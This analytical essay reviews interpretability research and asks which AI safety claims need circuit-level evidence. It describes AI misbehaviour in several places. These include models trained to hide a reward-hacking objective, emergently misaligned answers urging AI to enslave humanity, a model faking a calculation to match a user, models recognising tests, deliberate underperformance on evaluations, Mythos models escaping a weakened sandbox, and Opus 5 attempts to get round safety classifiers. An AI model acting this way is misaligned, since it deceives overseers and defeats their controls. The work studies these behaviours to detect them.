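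If *x* is more than a third, the factor is negative. For example, when *x* is 0.45, the source stays in the same state only a tenth of the time, so evidence for a state now is evidence against it at the next step. The influence of a token should then alternate in sign, from −0.35 to +0.12 to −0.04. A single attention head cannot produce this pattern, because its attention weights are never negative. Piotrowski and colleagues predicted that a network with one head would fail to form the full pattern and that adding a second head would fix this. Both predictions were correct. In the two-head network, the heads had opposite effects and together produced the alternation.

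This last step lets us answer more what-if questions about the network. From the belief states, we can predict how the ideal pattern will change if we change *x*, but the ideal is the same whether the network has one head or two. We need the argument about attention to predict that the number of heads matters, and for which sources. That argument also connects the problem to the network's parts, as 3M requires, because its terms correspond to attention weights and to the directions in which heads push the activations. A researcher who traced the two heads without the theory could have described the alternation but might not have known why the network needed it. I think this is the best case so far for using both kinds of explanation on one network, since neither the alternating source nor the limits of attention explains the two heads by itself.

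The predicted pattern fits the activations after attention closely when each hidden state moderately favours its own token, but less well towards the extremes. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the later reshaping in general terms without deriving it. They say that the details of their account break down when the first layer has many heads, as the layers of large language models do. They also leave open why training converges on this solution.

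### Recipes and rules

All these studies start from how researchers made the network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that this is the only thing about networks we understand much about at present. A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies an objective, a learning rule and an architecture, and students learn to understand it and adapt it to new tasks. We have no comparable understanding of the millions of weights that training produces.

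Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on the limits of compression. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to avoid losing. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, although people have long written instruction books about it. Recognising objects is probably more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Balloons, for instance, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network that uses such facts has to store them, and no description of them will be short. They report that compression methods could not readily reduce networks trained on a standard set of photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not understand even the compressed networks. They conclude that neuroscientists, too, should ask how the brain learns to work rather than how it works.

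The argument is convincing about complete descriptions, but it does not rule out a short explanation of one behaviour, which can leave out details such as the balloons. The networks trained to add modulo 113 have a compact description in terms of circles, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that we may one day understand a network trained on photographs. The recipe is also a poor guide to some differences between networks. Minor changes to it can determine whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm, and we could not tell which by reading the code. Differences between trained networks often come from the data, the part of the recipe that Lillicrap and Kording say we cannot communicate compactly.

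Part of the data may be easier to describe than they suggest. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that people produce text with the help of symbolic systems such as grammar, logic and programming languages. Cognitive scientists used to argue that human thought must run on symbols, because people combine ideas freely, say things nobody has said before and learn from few examples. Large networks now do much of this too. About 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data, and language models mostly follow the rules of syntax when they produce something new.

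Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these abilities are no longer good evidence for symbols inside the mind. They propose to keep symbolic systems at Marr's computational level, to describe the problem that both people and networks have to solve, and to use neural networks to describe how each approximates the solution. A grammar can then explain why a model writes "the dogs are" rather than "the dogs is" even if no part of the model contains a rule about plurals, because the model would have written something else if its training text had followed a different grammar.

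The grammar leaves out any network behaviour that does not follow the rules. For example, changing the capitalisation or spelling of a dangerous request can alter a model's response, which no grammar or logic would lead us to expect. Many solutions can also fit the same data. A learner told that the string "1, 2 → 3" is valid might infer that "3, 4 → 5" is valid because the numbers are in order, or that "3, 4 → 3" is valid because it reuses characters from the example. What a learner infers depends on its inductive biases, the assumptions that make it favour some solutions over others. Language models learn from trillions of words and people from perhaps 10 to 100 million, and models trained on amounts of text closer to a child's are much less impressive. So a description of English cannot by itself explain why both people and models end up speaking it.

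Wurgaft and colleagues are more optimistic about starting with the problem. They suggest that we may be able to explain how a network generalises from the structure of its data alone, if we assume a nearly ideal learner that prefers simple solutions and gains less from each new example. Their evidence comes from networks trained on data they generated themselves, where two predictors describe almost all of the networks' behaviour. Predictions for models trained on Internet text have been much weaker. McCoy and colleagues could predict which of two tasks GPT-4 would do worse on, but not how often it would get either right.

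## Which safety claims depend on circuit-level detail

How much we need to know about a network depends on what we want to claim about it. A rough prediction, such as that GPT-4 will do worse on rare tasks than on common ones, can help someone decide where to use a model, but it is little help to someone who has to promise that a model will never do a particular thing.

### Five kinds of safety claim

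Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer customers' emails and worries that the model will reveal one customer's details to another. The bank could make several claims about this risk.

| Claim | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| The model can leak details | At least one input on which it does |
| It rarely leaks on ordinary emails | A low rate of leaks among the emails that customers send |
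| It never leaks | No leak on any possible input |
| It has no hidden aim that would lead it to leak | Nothing inside the model that would steer it towards leaking once nobody is checking |
| A repair removed the cause of the leaks | The process behind the leaks is gone, and not just blocked on the emails that exposed it |

A single leaked account number proves that the model can leak, regardless of which units produced it. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a similar failure in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. One photograph is enough to show that this failure exists, but Kästner and Crook point out that ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to expect it. After researchers found units in CLIP that respond to both images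 and text, they could explain the failure and predict the effect of other labels. So knowledge of the internals can suggest where to look for a failure, even when the claim is only about behaviour.

A bank can estimate how often its model leaks confidential information by sampling the model's outputs. Sampling can't show that the model never leaks, because that claim covers every possible input and the bank can't check them all. It would have to prove something about the model or restrict what the model can do. For example, a filter that deletes every account number from outgoing emails would stop the model from leaking account numbers by email, whatever circuits it had.

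Claims about hidden aims and repairs are different because they concern causes inside the model. Behaviour is evidence for these claims, but their truth depends on those causes.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the bank picks 10,000 emails independently and at random from those its customers send, and the model leaks nothing. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of this result is

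(1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>

The chance of a clean record is about 37 per cent if *p* is 1 in 10,000, and about 5 per cent if *p* is 3 in 10,000. Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time, so the bank can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In general, *n* clean trials give an upper limit of about 3/*n* at this confidence level, so a limit of one in a million would take about three million clean emails.

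A limit of 3 in 10,000 may not be good enough, since a bank that answers 100,000 emails a day could still leak details 30 times a day. The limit also holds only if the trials are independent. If the 10,000 emails were 100 emails with 100 rewordings each, the limit could be as weak as 3 per cent.

The limit also applies only to the kind of email the bank sampled. The model might, for example, leak whenever an email contains a certain string of twelve random letters. Customers practically never type this string, so the leak rate on ordinary emails would be close to zero, and the clean record would reflect that accurately. But anyone who knew the string could cause a leak every time. Attackers search for inputs like this, so a low failure rate on ordinary inputs can't be used to estimate how often they will succeed.

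### The argument that circuits are needed

People who want to understand networks from the inside often start from this gap. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests cover only a small part of the possible inputs.
2. Systems that behave alike in every test can behave differently on other inputs.
3. Only the mechanism settles which of these systems we have.
4. Claims about untested inputs therefore depend on knowing the mechanism.

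Testing can hardly cover every possible input unless the network is tiny. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible inputs of ten tokens. Kästner and Crook conclude that exhaustive testing will often be infeasible, and that we also need to know how a system's components work together.

The film-review classifier that relied on actors' names supports the second premise, as do the two edge networks that differ only on a faulty reading. Queloz and Beckmann show why the premise matters in practice with the example of a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient and wants to know whether to trust its diagnosis. The model could score 95 per cent on a medical benchmark while relying on shortcuts that fail on unusual patients. The doctor could check its record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which she doesn't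 yet know. Queloz and Beckmann argue that only something that persists inside the model from case to case can justify trusting it on a new one.

Queloz and Beckmann use "sound circuitry" to mean features, connections and circuits that reliably track the parts of the world that matter to the task. In their medical example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a pregnant patient's symptoms and suggested asking about visual disturbances. Researchers found that features for her symptoms activated a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms. When they inhibited the preeclampsia feature, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis. This is much better evidence than a correct answer alone, but Queloz and Beckmann accept that it supports trust only for this type of diagnosis in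 this type of case.

The third premise is the weakest. We could identify which system we have from its mechanism, but we can also use theory or a well-chosen test, at least well enough for a particular claim. We saw this with the formula for layer normalisation and the swapped names in film reviews. Knowing a model's training data can also make some of the alternatives unlikely.

"Mechanism" can also mean something much less detailed than a full circuit. To predict that the film classifier will fail on a new review, we need to know that it uses actors' names, but not which attention heads carry them. Kästner and Crook accept that fairly abstract descriptions will often be enough, and Queloz and Beckmann say that trusting a model on one type of task does not require reconstructing the whole model. So the argument supports the need to know what a model responds to, but does not show that this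 knowledge must always come from circuits.

### Hidden aims

The argument is stronger when the worry is deception. Most faults don't depend on whether the model is being tested, so they appear about as often in tests as in use. But a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass the tests it recognised and misbehave in use. More tests would reveal this only if the model couldn't distinguish some of them from real use.

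In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares questioning a model that may be hiding something to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He argues that developers can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out because they don't understand their models' internal mechanisms. Even a model with nothing to hide may not behave as its explanations suggest. Queloz and Beckmann describe a test in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, tried to rhyme "out" with "soft", and then correctly said that they don't rhyme. A model that can state a safety rule may likewise fail to follow it.

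Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, they had found about 3 per cent at most. Examining so small a share might reveal a hidden aim, but, as with testing, failing to find one would be weak evidence that none exists.

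Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability will ever detect deception reliably enough. He expects no current line of research, including interpretability, to produce highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025). He argues that interpretability methods are error-prone, that researchers have no ground truth to check them against, and that it is hard to prove that deception is absent. But a sufficiently intelligent system could get around tests of its outputs. Nanda also criticises people who treat interpretability as the only viable approach because they demand rigour only of tests.

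He recommends using both as layers of defence. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same models. Suppose tests miss one deceptive model in ten, and an internal check misses one in five. If the misses are independent, only one deceptive model in 50 escapes both. If every model that fools the tests also fools the internal check, one in ten still escapes, the same as with the tests alone. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for very capable models, which is a good reason to develop internal checks that do not depend on the same assumptions as the tests.

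Such checks don't have to involve circuits. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", simple classifiers that read a property directly from a model's activations. A probe for deception uses white-box evidence without explaining how the model deceives. But researchers need examples of deception to train it on, and a model that lies because they told it to may differ internally from one with a hidden aim of its own. Understanding the mechanism might help them tell whether the two cases are alike.

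By December 2025 Nanda's team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team now judges its methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks related to safety. He drew on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering of the activations had worked better than complex methods. This is a sensible way to find useful tools, but a good result on these tasks doesn't show how a tool would perform on a kind of deception that none of them includes.

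One commenter on the Alignment Forum post doubts that a developer without behavioural evidence could persuade other people that a model is deceptive. A strange activation is less persuasive than a recorded act of sabotage. Behavioural evidence matters less when a developer is deciding whether to release its own model, because the developer can act on a suspicion.

### Whether a repair removed the cause

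When a model gives a bad answer, its developers can train it on examples of better ones. If the answers improve, the developers still don't know what changed inside the model. Suppose the developers of the film classifier retrain it on reviews in which they have swapped the names of 50 famous actors. The retrained classifier might judge the opinions in the review, or it might ignore those 50 names and keep using all the others. In either case, it would pass a test that used the same 50 names.

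The developers could distinguish the two versions by testing them on reviews with different names, so even a claim about causes does not always require examining the network's internals. But they can design this test only because they already know that names were the problem. Otherwise, they would have to guess which of a review's many features to vary.

Queloz and Beckmann add that failures which look the same can need different remedies. A model that lacks a sound mechanism for the task needs more basic training. If it has one that stays inactive, is wrongly applied or is outweighed by less reliable mechanisms, adjusting when and how strongly that mechanism acts may be enough. Or the model may just need more room to reason before it answers. In one of their examples, a study by Rai and colleagues, language models made mistakes in balancing brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed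 the reliable ones they already had. Amplifying the reliable ones could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

In safety, the more worrying mistake is the reverse one of assuming that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can no longer help with them. The model can still have the dangerous knowledge, and adding certain strings of text to a request can keep the refusal mechanism from activating. Tests can support the claim that a model refuses the kinds of requests they cover, but its ability to help depends on what remains inside it, and a record of refusals is poor evidence about that.

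Finding and removing the circuit behind a failure may not fix it, because networks often have backup circuits that can produce the same behaviour. Developers would still need to test the behaviour afterwards, preferably on inputs unlike those that exposed the failure.

### Working from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that circuits are the wrong place to start. They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could condense the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph. If someone could, they suggest, the model could probably have been far smaller.

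They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many units that correspond to a characteristic such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Since this method also examines the inside of a network, their disagreement with Amodei is mainly about how fine-grained the description should be. They suggest that his comparison with MRI supports their view, because an MRI scan shows blood flow in brain regions, not the activity of single neurons.

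Kästner and Crook had already answered the objection from complexity. Researchers are looking for patterns, which can recur many times in a network, so they don't have to examine 175 billion weights one by one. The circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1 involves about 50,000 weights, but its discoverers could describe it in a few sentences.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that any explanation short enough to understand leaves something out. The omissions probably include the rare cases where no simple rule works, and these are often the dangerous ones. This is a strong objection to concluding from a summary of a circuit that a model will never behave in a certain way. But it applies at least as much to representation engineering, because a single pattern of activations for honesty leaves out even more than a circuit does.

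They also cite a poor track record:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network's decision, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers.
- A unit in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear role until researchers tried a different collection of text.
- A team at DeepMind worked for months to find the components behind one task in the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, and the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
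- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and in March 2025 DeepMind gave them lower priority.

These failures are good reasons to distrust an explanation that nobody has tested on new inputs, and they show that circuit research took a lot of resources. They are weaker evidence that knowing the circuits would be useless, because in most of these cases the researchers turned out not to know them. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that representation engineering has made models more honest and harder to attack, but they do not scrutinize those results in the same way.

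*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* goes further, holding that people could probably achieve whatever they want from interpretability better by other means, particularly when the aim is to prevent deception. Kästner and Crook respond to doubts about the cost by saying that the research may be worth paying for only where the stakes are high, and that findings about one model may carry over to others. They also see an advantage in slowness, because requiring some mechanistic explanation before deployment would give political institutions time to react.

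### Measuring the value of detail

These arguments are hard to settle partly because the value of an explanation is hard to measure. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) were able to measure it for small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They turned explanations of the models into proofs of a minimum accuracy, then compared the proofs' lengths and the accuracy they guaranteed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity.

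Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks started from different random weights and on average were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs. There are only 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run a network on all of them. This proves the network's exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, but the proof is very long.

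To shorten it, they used what they had learned about the attention head. The attention the head gives a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number's size. For the input (5, 12, 9, 10), the 12 gets about 90 per cent of the attention and the 10 about 8 per cent. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to the attention they receive, so the model outputs 12.

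Because the head averages what it copies, the network's outputs on simple inputs determine some of its outputs on complicated ones. For example, if the network outputs 50 on every four-number input that ends in 41, contains 50 and has at most one other number, either 20 or 35, it must also output 50 on (20, 35, 50, 41). These simpler inputs include (20, 20, 50, 41) and (35, 50, 35, 41). A proof therefore has to check only inputs with up to three different numbers.

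Some proofs are even shorter because they use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They group all numbers well below the largest and assume the network does as badly on each as on the worst one in the group.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2<sup>47</sup>, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 2<sup>25</sup>, about 34 million | 95.31% |
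| Also group the smaller numbers | 2<sup>21</sup>, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using averages | 2<sup>21</sup>, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show the effect of knowing that some quantities in the network hardly vary with one of the input numbers. The better proof uses the averages of these quantities and assumes the worst only about the small deviations, which doubles the guarantee for about the same amount of computation.

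Using a little understanding of the networks made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Using more understanding made the proof another 16 times shorter but lowered the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. The guarantee weakens because the explanation is only approximately true of the networks, and a proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Among proofs that relied on the simple account of attention, the guarantees tended to be better for networks that fitted the account more closely.

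Random sampling is a better way to estimate average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.31 per cent allows for nearly 800,000 wrong answers, but the typical network gave about 13,000, and a random sample of 10,000 inputs would give a much closer estimate. However, the proof also establishes that the network is right on particular inputs that nobody has run. Sampling can't establish this, and a claim that a failure never occurs depends on it.

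Proofs can also expose gaps in an explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The networks averaged 100 per cent accuracy across all 14,400 inputs. Wu and colleagues then calculated how far a real network's scores could differ from those of an ideal network that follows a proposed explanation exactly. For example, if the right answer leads by 5 in the ideal network and the difference can change this lead by at most 3, the real network must be right, but if the difference could change it by 6, the proof can't guarantee the real network's answer.

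An explanation published by other researchers gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. Those researchers had tested it by intervening on their networks and found nothing wrong, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which lacked some of the structure it described.

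All of these networks were accurate, so the proofs failed because of gaps in the explanation rather than faults in the networks. A proof can also fail because its assumptions are needlessly pessimistic. A developer who required a proof before using a network would have rejected about half of these for no benefit. With only 14,400 inputs, the developer could have checked each network on every input instead.

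Gross and colleagues' transformers lacked the layers that process each position separately, which contain much of a normal transformer's non-linear computation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies such a layer in networks that add modulo 59 with the pizza algorithm. Earlier researchers had confirmed what the layer does by running every input. Yip and colleagues found that each unit contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Calculus gives the exact area, so they could calculate an upper limit on the layer's error from its weights, without running all 3,481 pairs of numbers. They counted the limit as meaningful if it was smaller than the quantity the layer computes, which is a modest standard.

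Nobody has done anything comparable for a large language model. One obstacle is that worst-case errors build up from layer to layer. If each layer introduces an error of up to 0.01 and can double any error it receives, the total error after ten layers could reach 10.23, more than a thousand times the error of one layer. In a real network many errors would probably cancel out, but a proof must allow for the worst case unless the cancellation can be shown. Gross and colleagues found that some of their own limits were orders of magnitude larger than the actual errors. They suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of typical behaviour. That would make larger networks easier to handle but give up the certainty that distinguishes a proof from a test.

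Another obstacle is that people have had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to build proofs from a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. The main experiments used a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The method gave meaningful limits within single layers but none for the whole model. Part of the error arises when several features affect the same unit at once. Penalising this during training raised the average share of the largest feature at each unit from 30 to 60 per cent, and the crosscoder reproduced the activations almost as well.

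A proof also needs a precise statement. "Outputs the largest of four numbers" is precise, and Gross and colleagues' method would work for any other formally specified standard. Nobody has yet written a formal specification for "does not deceive its user".

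## What audits and safety reports have relied on

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model never deceives its users, so auditors and developers rely on weaker evidence. They test the model's behaviour and sometimes add white-box evidence, which comes from its activations or weights. Most white-box evidence is far less detailed than a circuit. It may show that a pattern is active, or that changing the pattern changes the output, without showing the steps in between.

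### A model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic came closest to a controlled test of how much access to a model's internals helps auditors. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue an objective that it would not admit to. They first trained it on made-up documents describing 52 supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the errors and to conceal this when asked. The model put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. It also exploited errors that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had a general objective of scoring well with reward models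 and not just a set of habits.

Marks and colleagues trained a model and gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with it, without telling them how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all identified the model's objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so access to the weights may not explain their success. Anyone who found the documents about reward models in that data could have guessed the objective without looking at any activations. The teams used features from a sparse autoencoder, unusual prompts and searches of the data. Four teams is also a small sample. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access.

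In a follow-up, researchers who knew the objective compared eight auditing techniques. In one, they had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model had learned to conceal its objective when writing as the assistant, but the text it wrote as the user revealed information about the errors. So a team without the weights might have succeeded if it could prompt the model this way.

The teams were looking for a hidden aim. The case for circuits is strongest for this kind of claim, but none of the teams needed a circuit. An auditor can get a hypothesis from a feature that responds to text about reward models, then test it with a few requests for recipes. A circuit might have helped with the harder question of whether the model had a second objective that nobody had planted, but the audit provides no evidence on that. It also does not show how often a team would report an objective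 that did not exist, because every team examined the same model and had good reason to think there was something to find.

### Persona features

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers recommended that AI systems enslave humanity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, investigated the cause. Wang's team produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after this training, selected the features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each.

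The feature with the strongest effect responds most, in ordinary text, to the words of morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced them. Its activity also predicted which models would misbehave. In some cases its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, before behavioural tests had detected a problem.

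Steering in both directions is good evidence that the feature has a causal role. The result also helps explain why training on bad code and training on bad medical advice have similar effects, since the two have little in common except the sort of character who would knowingly give them to someone. Betley and colleagues had already found behavioural evidence that supports this explanation. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but did not start misbehaving elsewhere.

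Wang and colleagues did not trace how the training examples strengthen the feature or how the feature changes an answer. Those details would not overturn the finding that the feature drives much of the misbehaviour, but they could matter for repairing the model. Training on about 120 examples of good answers was enough to make a misaligned model behave well again on the tests, but the persona might be either gone or inactive until an unusual prompt reactivates it. Measuring the feature on more prompts would be a better check than reading more answers, though it would miss any misbehaviour that doesn't depend on the feature.

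### Probes for deception

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B for *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). One set of training examples contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another came from simple role-play. They tested the probes in quite different situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

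The probe scored a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one 96 to 99.9 per cent of the time, depending on the test. With its threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses.

At these rates, most alarms would be false if deception were rare. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million responses, the probe would catch about 97 of the 100 deceptive ones and flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct. The probe could still help someone who would otherwise have to read every response, but an alarm alone would prove very little. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues thought probes were promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

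Researchers could score the probe only on responses that somebody could label as deceptive, but people worry most about deception that nobody would recognise from the transcript. It is also unclear whether a model that lies on instruction resembles one with a hidden aim. If researchers found a circuit in which both kinds of lying relied on the same internal steps, and the probe read one of those steps, they would have a reason to expect it to work on cases that nobody has labelled. Without such evidence, the measured detection rate applies only to situations like those in the tests.

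### Circuits in a production model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model in public use. The two addition pathways and the preeclampsia feature discussed earlier come from that paper.

The researchers first trained a substitute for the part of each layer that processes positions separately, using features that are easier to interpret than single units. Then, for one prompt at a time, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and made a graph of the largest contributions. They tested the graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects matched its predictions. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". Replacing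 the Texas features with those for California made the model answer "Sacramento".

One of their cases bears directly on honesty. They asked the model to do a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation and arrived at 4. According to the graph, it had started from the user's answer and chosen an intermediate value that would lead there. This conclusion rests on a circuit, and the graph pointed to it from a single prompt, but a patient tester could have reached much of it from behaviour by varying the user's answer. If the intermediate value changes whenever the user suggests a different answer, it can't come from calculating the cosine.

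Lindsey and colleagues also examined the model with the hidden objective. Features for the supposed errors were active throughout its conversations as the assistant, even when none of the errors was relevant. This suggests that training had attached the objective to the assistant character as a whole. But the researchers already knew the objective, so the result shows that circuit tracing can describe such an objective, not that it can discover one.

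"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases are successes. An auditor who traced ten prompts could therefore expect two or three useful graphs, and probably fewer if the prompts were long. Deception may well involve more complicated computation than naming a state capital, and if so, the method would fail most often where auditors most need it. The graphs also hold attention patterns and normalisation divisors fixed, so even with more effort they would not explain why a head attends to one word and not another. They would miss an effect like that of the confidence neurons in GPT-2, which act by changing a divisor.

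### When a model recognises a test

Researchers can sometimes tell that a model has recognised a test because its output mentions being tested. When it doesn't, they have to look at the model's activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to turn an activation into a written description. One copy of the language model writes the description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. It does not reward descriptions for being readable or true, although they became more informative during training.

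Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test even though its output never mentioned one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases by independent methods. Such checks are necessary because a language model that writes descriptions can add its own conclusions. If someone asks for a cake recipe to serve forty people, the describing model, rather than the audited model, might have inferred that "the user is a baker". Very flexible mappings between networks and algorithms have the same weakness.

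The hidden-objective audit left open whether white-box access is enough without the model's training data. On a benchmark in which automated agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents given the method's descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed without that data. White-box access can therefore be enough, at least for a model made misaligned on purpose.

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported that language models have a shared workspace of verbalizable representations, meaning internal states whose content can be put into words. Auditors could use such a workspace to read much of the information a model is using without tracing how the model arrived at it. They would still have to account for whatever the network computes outside the workspace.

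A model may recognise a test without this making its results misleading. To check, researchers can subtract the pattern associated with recognising a test and run the test again. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting such patterns modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. The technology site allthings.how reports a larger increase in deceptive behaviour for the later Opus 4.7 than for earlier models, which Anthropic had not fully resolved before release. Fewer than 1 per cent of the transcripts in the main behavioural audit of Opus 4.7 mentioned evaluation, so someone who read only the transcripts would have had little reason to worry.

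This is probably the clearest case in which white-box evidence has changed how much a company can learn from its safety tests. That evidence required a pattern and a way to suppress it, but not a circuit. A circuit could still help to interpret the size of the effect, because subtracting a pattern can disturb other things the network is doing, and that disturbance might cause some of the extra misbehaviour. Subtracting unrelated patterns of the same size would be an easier way to check this.

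Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's November model in more than 1,800 scenarios. The model worked inside a sandbox (a restricted computing environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, and it could complete most of the tasks only by escaping.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
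|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. This suspicion might account for some of the drop in escape rate, from 39 per cent for Mythos 5 to 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. To explain the whole drop, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise the test and hold back in about 92 per cent of the scenarios in which it would otherwise have escaped. That seems a lot, so some of the improvement is probably real. But if it recognised half of those scenarios, its escape rate in situations it didn't recognise as tests would be about 6 per cent, twice the measured rate. We can't tell from the measured rates which case is closer to the truth, but we might be able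 to by suppressing the model's representations of being tested and repeating the test.

### What Anthropic's verdicts rest on

Companies usually publish a system card with each new model, which describes the model and reports the tests done before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls the model the company's most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit. Anthropic also monitored use of the model within the company, and fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs involved attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic judged that the model made these attempts to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal.

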